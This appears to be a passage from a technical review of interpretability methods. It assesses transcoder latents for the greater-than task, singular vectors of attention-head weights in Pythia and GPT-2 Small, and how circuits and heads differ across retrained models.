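Makelov and colleagues tested greater-than by swapping latents, which is evidence of causal control. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares the same circuit with a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces MLPs rather than attention. Each transcoder latent takes the input of one layer's MLP and helps predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones. The task is a sensible choice because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

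Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a transcoder with 589,824 latents. They selected the most influential latents on a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They then varied the starting year and calculated how much each selected latent raised or lowered every possible answer.

The latents partly resemble the known neurons. The latent that contributes most to the answer 18 promotes years above 12, especially those above 60. But it does so largely regardless of the starting year, so it promotes 62 even if the war started in 90. Another latent contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and a third only when it is 11. Others promote even numbers or multiples of five, and one promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

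This evidence shows only a resemblance, and the researchers picked some of the latents by hand. They didn't test whether intervening on the latents moves the model's cutoff between valid and invalid years. The latents could implement greater-than together, with different ones active for different starting years, but calculating each latent's effect separately can't show this. Selecting latents on one prompt also favours those that suit the year 11. The researchers suggest that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

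### Singular vectors of the query and key weights

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* studies where heads attend, without training a dictionary at all. The attention score between a query token $r$ and a key token $s$ depends on the matrix $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$. Its singular value decomposition splits the score into separate terms:

$$r^\top \Omega\, s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(r^\top u_k)(v_k^\top s).$$

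Each term is large only if the query token has a large component along $u_k$ and the key token has one along $v_k$. If these directions match the features the head uses, a few terms should explain why it attends to a particular token. In a toy model with known features, training aligned the singular vectors with the features relevant to attention.

In Pythia-160M, the researchers used an IOI prompt and the heads from a published circuit. They calculated how far the attended token's score exceeded the average score of the others, and counted how many terms were needed to reach that difference. Typically one to four were enough. Results were similar for most heads in GPT-2 Small over 128 prompts. The count may understate how many terms matter because it ignores negative ones. For example, if the terms are 5, 2 and −4, the total is 3, which the first term alone reaches.

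The split in Pythia was also sparse by a second measure, which treats positive and negative terms alike. The sparsity disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so it depends on the vectors' particular directions. It developed during Pythia's training, as it had in the toy model.

The test confirms a prediction about how features and weights should be related. It takes its heads from the circuit, so it can't provide independent evidence about them. It also doesn't identify what the directions represent in Pythia or change them to control the answer. A closer comparison could use name-mover 10.0 in GPT-2 Small, where the supervised dictionary has already split the attention score by IO, S and Pos. If the singular vectors match the model's features, the terms that matter most should correspond to those attributes.

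### A new model needs a new reference circuit

Most public SAEs for larger models come without a head-by-head circuit to test them against. The IOI circuit from GPT-2 Small can't simply be reused, because head numbers don't correspond between models and even a head's role may not carry over.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, with different random seeds, on simple stories and a task that requires the model to recall a code word. All six models learned the task, and each used different heads. In one of them, removing four heads from the first layer reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. Since the heads differed even though the architecture and task were the same, even a retrained copy of GPT-2 Small would need its own list of heads.

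The basic mechanism of induction transfers better. Xu selected heads whose attention showed a strong induction pattern, then removed them. In every model tested, the largest of which had seven billion parameters, a group of three to six heads was necessary for induction. This is causal evidence about heads, but the three largest models had a baseline of only 1 to 5% on the random sequences used to set the selection threshold.

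Models may differ more on tasks that combine several steps. Xu studied IOI, greater-than, sequences and variable binding, and reports that model families rely on different main attention patterns for the same composed task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* only summarises this result and leaves the data to a companion paper, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the induction experiments. If the result holds, an SAE could lack latents for Pos in a new model because that model solves IOI in another way.

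Automatic methods make locating a new circuit less work. In another part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues keep between 0.1% and 100% of a model's connections and measure how far the resulting circuits' performance is from the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match. On IOI, the best gradient-based methods scored 0.01 to 0.04 in GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

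A circuit that preserves performance can still have the wrong connections. In an InterpBench-inspired model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, two variants of these methods separated true connections from false ones with AUCs of only 0.71 and 0.81. The methods also don't determine what information the connections carry. Before scoring a dictionary in a new model, researchers therefore still need to patch the selected heads with outputs from prompts that change one property at a time, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI.
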